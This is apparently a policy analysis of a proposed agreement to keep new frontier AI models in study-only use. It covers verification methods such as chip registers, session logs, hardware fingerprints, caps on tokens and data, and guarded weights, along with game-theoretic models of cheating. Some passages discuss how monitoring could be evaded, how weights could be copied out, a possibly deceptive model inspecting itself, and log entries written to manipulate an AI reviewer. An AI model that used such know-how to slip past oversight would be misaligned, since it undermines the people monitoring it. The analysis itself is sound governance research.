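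Outsiders already have trouble checking claims about AI systems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had not disclosed its prompts or the computing time for individual problems. A non-deployment agreement would forbid the release Sutherland asked for, though an exception like California's could let outside mathematicians run the model for evaluation.

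An independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI consulted, had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But the group also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that scientists cannot use, Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports. A non-deployment agreement would close new frontier models to most scientists, so by the group's standard developers should not run these tests on them while it lasted.

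A compromise might let a developer publish solutions that do not help anyone build AI, as long as everyone gets them at once. Publishing a theorem openly gives the developer little advantage over its rivals. But some of the research overlaps with AI development. Engadget lists improvements to key computer algorithms among the results, and some of those might make AI training cheaper.

### Acting on answers and reading the model's insides

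Microscope AI seems to avoid the problem, because people act only on what they find inside the model. The 722 manuscripts are outputs, so a strict microscope rule would forbid OpenAI from using them, but would allow it to use the same mathematics if researchers had found it in the weights.

That distinction is weaker than it looks, because researchers could build software that reads a model's answer from its internal activity before the model produces any output. In Olah's Google Translate example, people study the model's linguistic knowledge. But a developer could also use the model's internals to translate web pages, which would be an ordinary translation service.

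A better test may be whether people gain general knowledge they can understand and check, or just an answer to a particular case. A rule about how proteins fold would pass even if it first appeared in the model's output, while a recommendation about which company to buy would fail even if researchers had found it in the weights. Most mathematical proofs would pass, since a mathematician can in principle check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. This test is closer to the spirit of microscope AI, in which people use their own improved understanding to make decisions. But it is also vaguer, and any government could describe the advice it wanted as knowledge.

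The table applies these rules to the main activities. "New model" means a frontier model made after the agreement takes effect.

| Activity | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model, selling access to it or handing over its weights | Forbidden | Puts the model to work for others, and nobody can recall weights |
| Using a new model to write code or run experiments for AI research | Forbidden | Speeds up the developer's research without any release |
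| Using a new model in government or the armed forces | Forbidden | Otherwise a state could use its own laboratories to escape the ban |
| Selling a smaller model trained on a new model's outputs | Forbidden | Carries much of the new model's ability out of the laboratory |
| Running a new model on test problems and reporting its scores | Permitted | Researchers have to run a model to study it |
| Publishing the solutions a new model wrote during a test | Disputed | The same run is both a test and useful work |
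| Acting on general knowledge that researchers read inside a new model | Permitted | This is the purpose of a study-only strategy |
| Using a new model to do interpretability work on other models | Disputed | Helps study, but requires the skills of an AI researcher |
| Continuing to use models that were already on the market | Permitted | The agreement concerns new abilities, though upgrades are a problem |
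| Using a narrow scientific model | Permitted | It is not a frontier model, unless someone built it from one |
| Publishing findings that help others build stronger models | Disputed | Study needs openness, but the findings could help a party that cheats |

### AI systems that do the interpretability work

Researchers may need AI agents to inspect large models, because people cannot read everything that the tools produce. An agreement that banned such agents outright might make the study it is meant to protect impractical. But an agent that can inspect a network, form ideas about it and write code to test them can also do much of the work of improving it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Pistillo quotes, asks developers to describe how they use their models "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A non-deployment agreement would have to permit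 oversight and evaluation but forbid development, although the same agent might do all three.

An agreement could allow only older, already permitted models to inspect new ones. This rule would be simple to state, and it would stop a new model from inspecting itself, which is desirable if the model might be deceptive. However, the inspectors would fall further behind the models they inspect with every generation.

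### Models already in use

Almost nobody proposes withdrawing the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues would allow its continued use under their training ban, and a non-deployment agreement would probably have to do the same to attract any support. The agreement would then need a cut-off date, which would give companies a reason to release whatever models they had before then. It would also have to state whether a model in internal use on that date counts as already in use. If it does, a company could keep using its best unreleased model indefinitely.

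Developers can also change existing models. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and a treaty could likewise treat such versions as new models. But much recent progress has come from using more computation when a model runs, which requires no change to the weights. A developer could therefore make a permitted model considerably better without modifying it.

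An agreement of this kind would still allow some deployment of AI in AI research. If models on sale in August 2026 were leading part of Anthropic's research, they could continue to do so. A study-only developer could use the same models, so it would no longer be at a disadvantage, but its rivals' research would not slow to the pace of 2024.

### Narrow scientific models

The ban applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose by definition. It would not cover a narrow model such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes. Hardly anyone who worries about AI systems that act on their own would want to stop people using AlphaFold. But some narrow models, for instance in biology, carry other risks that separate rules would have to address.

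Companies would then have an incentive to call their models narrow. Under SB 53, the test is whether the developer trained the model on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many different tasks. This is a fair start, but a developer could restrict a general model to chemistry through instructions alone, leaving its other abilities intact. AlphaEvolve is built for the specific job of designing algorithms, but it runs on general-purpose models. Under the agreement, whether a system counts as narrow should depend on the underlying model, whatever product the developer has built on it.

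### May developers publish what they learn?

Findings from interpretability research can make models safer, but they can also help people build stronger ones. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) faced this problem in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. The institution might find ways to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model, and anyone who applied these methods to the largest models could make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have the institution's research vetted before it is shared, even with researchers from member countries. The institution would release scientific breakthroughs first, once it had verified that they posed no safety risk. Scher and colleagues go further, and would have governments prohibit research on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence.

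Secrecy hurts a study-only developer more than it would hurt a monopoly. The developer hopes to influence how other people build and use AI, which it cannot do with findings it keeps to itself. Outsiders also could not tell whether the findings were correct. Publication is less dangerous once an agreement is in force, because the parties are forbidden to put stronger models to work. The remaining danger is that countries outside the agreement, or parties preparing to cheat, could use published methods to get more out of their chips.

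The agreement could sort findings by what they enable. Developers would immediately publish methods for detecting deception or hidden faults, and would send a joint review body any methods that make models cheaper or more capable. Many findings would belong in both groups. If researchers discover that large parts of a network contribute nothing, an auditor can skip those parts, and an engineer can delete them to make the model cheaper to run. The review body would have to decide such cases before researchers elsewhere made the same discovery. Its members would also see every party's most useful findings before anyone else, so the parties would probably fight over who appointed them.

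## Could inspectors tell that a model is only being studied?

Inspectors could probably detect a party that put thousands of copies of a frontier model to work in a data centre they were already watching. They would have much more trouble detecting one that used a few copies for something valuable, such as improving its next model or advising its generals. In both cases the party would be entitled to own the chips and run the model on them, so the inspectors would have to work out its purpose.

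### Why training is easier to check

A frontier training run uses thousands of connected, specialised chips for months. Under a training ban, inspectors need to establish that no such run is taking place. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have states register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

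A non-deployment agreement permits the training run, so inspectors can't detect a violation from the run's size. The agreement also has to permit inference for study, which runs on the same chips that would serve customers. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. They write that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They warn that these checks could become impossible if AI advances much further before states agree.

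One of the better tools for enforcing a training ban would not work for a non-deployment agreement. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore put chips in small groups with slow connections between the groups, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Under a non-deployment agreement, this would block large training runs, which are permitted, without preventing deployment.

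Most of the research so far is about training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers only unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cover deployment in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), using published research and 18 expert interviews, but they point out that the field has examined few practical questions in detail. Scher and colleagues also rely on a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and others.

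*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the fullest estimates of readiness. These assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

| Tool | What it could establish | Development time, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | What staff know about how the model is used | Under 1 year |
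| Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs | Whether a session resembles forbidden work | 1–2 years |
| Secure hardware that identifies the running model | Whether it is the declared model | 1–4 years |
| AI reviewer that reads secret records and reports only a verdict | Whether the records look like study | 1–4 years |
| Security that keeps weights in one data centre | Where the model can run | 1–5 years |
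| Controls on nearly all the world's AI chips | Whether any of them runs an unapproved model | 2–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart thought a government that prioritized this work could have minimal versions in months. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building controls into chips.

### Locating and counting chips

Countries could start counting chips now. Under the simplest scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares its data centres, inspectors check a random sample of the chips, and cameras show whether anyone moves them. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. But it would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake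 the chip's location.

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are being used for. The count helps by limiting what a cheat can do outside the declared sites, and it limits training models better than running them.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model, and Scher and colleagues would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Suppose each cluster can run 100 AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) A party that wanted to run 30,000 agents in secret would need 300 clusters, or 4,800 chips, costing about $150 million. The clusters would not need fast connections to each other, because each would run a complete copy of the model. Training is harder to split across clusters,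 though developers are getting better at it.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. A ban on use would have to cover even these smallest groups of chips, which a ban on training can mostly ignore.

### Inspectors on site

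Inspectors who work at a site can check more than the number of chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors similar continuous access to large data centres and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some research organisations.

An inspector in the data centre can see machines, electricity use and network traffic, but can't tell from these whether the model is handling a researcher's test or a customer's request. Checking what the model is connected to would probably be more useful. A model under study needs text to read and perhaps some imitation tools to practise on, but not the developer's real code, email or customer systems. If the agreement banned those connections, inspectors would have something definite to look for, although an employee could still copy the model's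 answers by hand.

Inspectors could also look for the effects of use. Scher and Thiergart expect that widespread use in an economy would be fairly easy to notice, but that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, might not be. Rivals would worry about those two in particular. The evidence would be even harder to interpret because companies could still use permitted older models. If a company's engineers suddenly produced twice as much code, the company could attribute the increase to one of those models.

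The sites that rivals most want to see are also likely to be the least open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks there. Armed forces may not accept any inspection otherwise, but military use is hard to spot even with full access.

### Controls on the chips

A secure processor attached to an AI chip could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with what the operator has declared, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A tamper-proof case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open the case. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

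Secure hardware can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the model running is the one the developer declared and, in principle, to restrict chips to approved models.

With these controls, inspectors would know which model is running, where, and for how long, but not why. The controls could also hinder study, because interpretability researchers often alter a model to see what changes, as Olah's team did in its auditing game. Each alteration produces a new fingerprint, so inspectors would have to approve altered models quickly or exempt them. A developer could misuse a broad exemption to run a model built for work.

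### Logs of what the model did

A log of every session's inputs and outputs would be the most direct evidence of purpose. Inspectors would need to know that the log was accurate and complete.

Inspectors could test the entries by rerunning some sessions in a data centre that all parties trust. Suppose they rerun one session in every thousand, chosen at random, and a rerun always exposes a false entry. If a developer falsified 1,000 entries, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 false entries, it would be over 99%. So inspectors need to rerun very little of the work to catch large-scale falsification. But Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and it would also need its own copy of the dangerous weights.

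Missing entries need a different check, because inspectors cannot repeat a session they don't know about. They would have to add up the computing time used by the declared sessions and check that too little remained for a violation. In the earlier illustration, 30,000 agents needed 4,800 chips. That is less than 5% of capacity at a site with 100,000 chips, so the accounts would have to be accurate to within a few per cent. A developer could easily lose that much to idle time and failed experiments.

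Even if a log were true and complete, inspectors could not tell from it alone whether a session was a test or real work. If the model had repaired some software, they could check whether the repairs appeared in the developer's products. This would catch careless cheating, but an engineer or a permitted older model could rewrite the repairs first.

The logs would also contain research results and trade secrets, so a developer would not want inspectors from a rival country to read them. Scher and Thiergart suggest having an AI system read sensitive material and report only a conclusion. All parties would have to trust the system, and it would have to resist log entries written to manipulate it.

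### Limits on volume

Inspectors might not have to judge what a model is being used for if they limited how much text it processes. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers who each read 100,000 tokens of a model's output a day, about the length of a novel, for a total of 20 million tokens. The 30,000 agents from the earlier illustration, writing 50 tokens a second around the clock, would produce about 130 billion tokens a day, or 6,500 times as much. Under a daily cap of 20 million tokens, a laboratory that cheated could run fewer than five of these agents around the clock.

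But people read only a small part of the text that interpretability research puts through a model. To find out what a component of the model responds to, researchers run large collections of text through the model and record when the component becomes active. If a concept appears once in every 10 million tokens and they want 1,000 examples, they need 10 billion tokens, which would take 500 days under the cap. A cap high enough to let them finish in one day would also allow more than 2,300 agents to work all day.

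Separate caps for reading and writing would help, since the experiment has the model read a lot and write almost nothing. But some forbidden uses have the same pattern. An intelligence agency could have a model read millions of intercepted messages and mark the few that matter. A developer could have a small permitted model write drafts, while the frontier model only reads them and marks where it would have written something else. Engineers already use this method to make large models run faster.

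Studying agents also requires generating many tokens. If OpenAI's evaluation on 4,000 mathematics problems took 12,000 hours at 50 tokens a second, the model generated about 2.2 billion tokens. That would take 108 days under a daily cap of 20 million tokens, yet the 30,000 agents would generate as many in 24 minutes.

A cap set to suit research would still stop a company from serving millions of customers, but it would not stop a head of government from asking a frontier model for advice every morning.

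### Guarded weights and breakout time

Breakout time is the time between deciding to break an agreement and using the forbidden capability. A party that breaks a training ban has to assemble its chips and train a model, which gives other countries months to notice and respond. Under a non-deployment agreement, the party already has a trained model, chips that run it and staff who operate it every day. It could begin using the model within hours, at least for work inside its own laboratory.

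Moving the model to a secret site would be quick. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits, which a line carrying 10 billion bits a second would copy in about 13 minutes. The weights would also fit on a memory card.

The procedures in Scher and colleagues' draft are fast by the standards of treaties, but they could be too slow to catch a short session. A party suspected by another has five days to explain itself. If the governing council orders a special inspection, the country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council acts by consensus and at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block a special inspection of its own sites. By the time inspectors arrived, the developer could have ended the session, and the chips would look as they did before it. Late or missed detection also makes cheating more attractive.

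Scher and Thiergart regard guarding the weights as the most promising way to monitor inference. Inspectors have to know about every running copy of a model, and the simplest way to ensure that is to keep the weights in one or a few closely watched data centres. The security would have to withstand the country that operates the site as well as outside thieves. It would also have to start during training, because developers save copies of a model as they train it.

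Inspectors could limit the data that leaves such a site, an idea Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2024 for keeping model weights from getting out. At about four bytes a token, the researchers' 20 million tokens a day come to 80 megabytes, so smuggling the trillion-weight model out over the network at that rate would take 34 years. The limit would hardly affect interpretability research, since researchers could bring in as much text as they liked and run it through the model on site. It seems better than a cap on tokens processed. But it would not stop a developer from using the model to design a better training method, which might amount to a few pages of code. Guards would also have to search people for memory cards.

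Technical locks could lengthen breakout time. Developers could encrypt weights so that only certain chips can read them, and Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their approval. A party that left the agreement would then have to defeat the locks or obtain other chips. But the locks would have to withstand a state with unlimited physical access to them, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough. Encryption would also be useless if someone had secretly copied the weights beforehand. Without reliable locks, breakout time stays close to zero, which is one of the stronger arguments for banning training as well.

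### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work in a laboratory usually know what its models are for, so whistleblower programs and interviews have an advantage over every technical tool. Governments could set up both within a year. Scher and colleagues propose that states protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract terms that stop them speaking, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors interview staff in neutral places, with the staff's safety guaranteed.

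Large-scale use would be hard to hide from employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, and a company whose models did much of its research could not keep that from its own researchers. Small-scale use would be easier to hide, because a few officials could use a model for military planning while everyone else in the laboratory honestly described their own work as study. Relying on employees to inform inspectors also works better in some countries than in others, because people under close surveillance take a much greater risk by contacting a foreign inspector.

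Employees can report a violation only if they recognise it, and they might honestly disagree about a case like OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. Interviewers would get more reliable answers by asking about facts, such as who received the model's answers and whether anyone put them into a product.

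## Who would gain by breaking the agreement, and when would it hold?

Inspectors would probably miss a party that used a frontier model on a small scale, so the agreement would last only if most parties would rather keep it than cheat. Companies and states have different reasons to cheat, and some important actors would never have signed.

### What companies would give up

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI's was close to $70 billion in late September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Both figures are unaudited and are based on recent sales scaled up to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months. The OpenAI figure is less certain,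 because The Business Times had reported a little over $40 billion about seven weeks earlier.

A company with Anthropic's reported revenue would lose about $5.4 billion a month if it withdrew every model. A non-deployment agreement would cost it less at first, since existing models would probably stay on sale. If every competitor also held back, customers could not buy anything better elsewhere, and the company would mostly lose growth. If it held back alone, it would also lose its customers, because the top-ranked model changes so often that the company's best product would be out of date within months.

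Investors would resist even a joint agreement, because they have paid for data centres expecting customers to use them. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. A government that signed might have to explain a fall in its voters' pensions. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, but a company that held back alone would probably lose the researchers who most want to work at the frontier.

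### What states would gain

States care less about subscriptions than about power relative to their rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI agents to do the work of a skilled workforce, so that a country's economic strength would come to depend on how many AI chips it has. They also describe military uses that could upset nuclear deterrence, such as finding submarines or mobile missile launchers that a rival needs to keep hidden.

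*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. When ψ is 1, a rival's gain hurts a country as much as an equal loss of its own. In that case, a country that holds back alone is worse off, but two equally capable countries are equally secure whether both deploy or both abstain. By this measure, an agreement gives them nothing, so its benefits would have to come from lower danger or lower costs.

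Governments may not give the danger much weight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The uses that tempt states most, such as cyber operations and military planning, need few copies of a model, so a state could get much of what it wanted in secret. A company that broke the agreement to win back its customers would have to do so in public.

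### Actors outside the agreement

A country or company that never signed could deploy whenever it had a good enough model. It would take the customers that the parties had given up, so the parties would gain less from abstaining. The parties could slow outsiders down by guarding their research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a country six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because there is less and less to copy. The 81% is not a measurement, because Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario.

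### One decision, two kinds of game

Suppose two parties each decide whether to deploy their new models. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one party, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival abstains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Party abstains | 6 | 0 |
| Party deploys | 10 | 3 |

If the rival abstains, a party gets 10 by deploying and 6 by abstaining. If the rival deploys, the party gets 3 by deploying and nothing by abstaining. In this prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 6. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people who want their country to race, and disputes it. The paper argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook how racing makes rivals more likely to race.

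The incentives change if deployment is dangerous enough. Suppose that any deployment, by either party, exposes both to a disaster with an expected loss of L. If the rival abstains, deploying yields 10 − L, which is less than the 6 from abstaining when L is above 4. If the rival deploys, the party suffers the loss anyway and gets 3 more by deploying too. Each party therefore wants to do whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, in which a promise to abstain can hold without any punishment, provided each side believes the other.

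How sure a party must be that its rival will abstain depends on the expected loss, L. If q is the probability that the rival abstains, abstaining has an expected payoff of 6q − L(1 − q) and deploying has one of 10q + 3(1 − q) − L. Abstaining is better when q is above 3/(L − 1). With an expected loss of 5, a party has to be more than 75% sure of its rival, but with an expected loss of 10 it has to be only about 33% sure. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start to build this confidence by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their internal models can do.

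This works only if the parties share the danger. If only the party that deployed bore the loss, an L above 4 would make abstaining the better choice in every case, and nobody would need an agreement. The parties' beliefs about the danger also matter more than the true figure. If a disaster would mean a loss of 40 on this scale, L exceeds 4 only for a party that thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%.

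### More rivals, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

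Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With n teams, enmity e and a shared safety level s, winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. The extra risk lowers it by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero.

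The risk rises when the teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, it goes from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This need not contradict the advice to share information, because the teams in this model choose only once and cannot make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking it, so they can use information only to compete. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Not every company or government believes this.

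*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can outweigh the benefit of winning. When the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less, they may face an assurance game or a race that neither can leave. In an asymmetric case, the leader prefers to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

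These models support a broad agreement over a promise by one developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a model of three competing laboratories. In its model, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but not as much. The timings depend on assumptions borrowed from a scenario, and the laboratories choose how fast to do research, not whether to sell the results.

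### How quickly must the parties discover a breach?

In a prisoner's dilemma that the parties face repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can keep them honest. Suppose each party abstains until it discovers a breach, and then deploys forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a party gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. A party that keeps the agreement gets 6 in every period, worth 6/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaks it gets 10 for the k periods before its rival finds out, and 3 afterwards, worth

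[10(1 − δ^k) + 3δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 6 ≥ 10 − 7δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 3) ≈ 0.57.

For a party to keep the agreement, its discount factor δ must be at least 0.57 if the rival would discover a breach after one period, and at least 0.87 if discovery would take four. A party with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 will keep the agreement if it expects its rival to find out within ten months, but at 0.9 the limit is five months. A company close to running out of money would have a low discount factor, as would a government that expected the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

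The same fraction gives the minimum probability with which inspectors must catch a cheat when the parties decide only once. If a cheat gets 3 when its rival catches it in time and 10 otherwise, that minimum is 4/7, or 57%. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* uses payoffs of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 in place of 10, 6, 3 and 0, and the minimum is only 32%, so inspectors need not be close to infallible to deter a cheat. But at exactly 32%, a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time, which a government might find unacceptable even if cheating brought no gain on average.

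### When punishment comes too late

The calculation assumes that a cheat's payoff falls to 3 once its rival responds. If deploying first gives a lasting advantage, the payoff falls only to some higher value r, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 4/(10 − r). At r = 5 the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.8. At r = 6 it reaches 1, and no party that discounts the future at all will keep the agreement, because a cheat is as well off after its rival responds as it was before the breach.

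Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* how such an advantage can arise. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Both risk a disaster once the leading model outruns safety knowledge, and each earns more when its own models improve and less when its rival's do. The firms can hide new models from each other for a time. If g is one half, a firm that races in secret for 12 months while the other keeps pace with safety knowledge has a six-month lead when the other finds out. The second firm then races too, but never closes the gap.

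The result depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At low risk, the firms cannot sustain restraint however quickly they discover breaches.
- At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the period of secrecy is shorter than a certain limit.
- At high risk, they can sustain it however long the secrecy lasts, because neither wants to outrun safety in the first place.

Punishment matters only in the intermediate case. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

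An agreement can weaken over time even if nobody cheats. In Gan's model, countries pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. Deterring it takes more monitoring each month, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, a planned 36-month pause, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it stays worth paying for until month 31.8, and from then on the pause is due to end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan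 also notes that a follower that cheated in the example would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. It is therefore an assumption that a temporary lead would be decisive.

One advantage of a non-deployment agreement over a pause is that training continues, so a party that discovers a breach has an up-to-date model it can deploy almost at once. The cheater keeps only the lead it gained before then. If it used its model for AI research and worked 1.2 times as fast, the rough estimate for OpenAI's agents in late 2026, it would need 30 months to gain a six-month lead, which would give its rival plenty of time to notice. If it worked twice as fast as normal, it would need only six months, less than the 6.9 months that Gan's main example requires. A cheater that used its model to break into its rival's computers might gain a decisive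 advantage much sooner.

But continued training also makes cheating more tempting, because the parties' unused models would become more capable each year and the payoff from deploying alone would grow. If that payoff rose from 10 to 20 while the others stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.82. A training ban would limit this temptation because nobody would have the better models.

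### Do the parties want to hold back at all?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that AI companies are not mainly in a prisoner's dilemma, because too many of them do not want to slow down. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says that some do not believe in the risks and others may accept them for the chance of enormous success. He thinks that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would welcome the better odds of winning and find it easier to recruit. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry.

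Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, because it helps to justify working at Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president. His argument still needs an answer. In the table, it means that some parties value joint deployment at more than 6. Game theorists call this Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has an example in which two players get 2 each per round if both are unsafe and 1 each if both are safe. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe get 59 each. Two who are always unsafe get 68 each, before accounting for the risk that they lose everything, so they do better unless that risk is above about 13%. Players who agree on every payoff but not on that risk can therefore disagree about whether they are in a dilemma.

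Company leaders have since sounded more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace development. But it is easy to support a call that binds nobody, and slowing down is easier to accept than keeping finished models off the market. Karnofsky's objection is probably strongest against a voluntary agreement among companies. He also says that a high degree of safety would require everyone to comply with the same rules and government policy to play an important part. Although a law can bind companies without their consent, an agreement between states needs the consent of each state it binds, and a government that sees little danger and expects to win the race has no reason to sign.

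### Could penalties keep the parties honest?

If inspectors catch a breach with probability p, the penalty must be at least 4/p to outweigh the gain of 4 from deploying alone. At p = 0.8 that is 5, but at p = 0.25 it is 16, more than the whole payoff from deploying. If a company expected to earn an extra $40 billion from a breach and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $160 billion. Governments could threaten executives with prison or withdraw a company's right to operate, which would probably deter more than a fine.

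Nobody has the authority to make a major power keep the agreement. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to a country that breaks it, which might work against a small country that imports all its chips. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that sought AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks that spoil a training run or, at the extreme, physical attacks on its data centres. They think such projects are easy enough to sabotage that the threat already restrains the great powers. States would make this deterrence more stable by stating in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

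Sabotage is a poor way to enforce a non-deployment agreement, because the agreement allows the large training runs that rivals would be watching for. A state that could not distinguish study from use would have to tolerate both or attack a laboratory that might be complying. Destroying a data centre would also leave any hidden copy of the weights intact, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues call for states to deploy AI in weapons and throughout the economy, and they propose the threat of sabotage to deter attempts to dominate, not deployment itself.

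Gan shows that a country will carry out even the milder threat, to deploy in return, only if the power it would recover is worth the extra cost and danger of a race. With the shared loss described earlier, responding is worth 3, so the threat is credible only if a second deployment adds less than 3 to the expected loss. A government that fears these systems more will therefore be less willing to answer a breach by deploying its own.

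### Could shared benefits do better?

The parties could also make the agreement worth more to those who keep it. If sharing raised the payoff of joint abstention from 6 to 8, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement would fall from 0.57 to 0.29. If a breach went unseen for four periods, the minimum would fall from 0.87 to 0.73.

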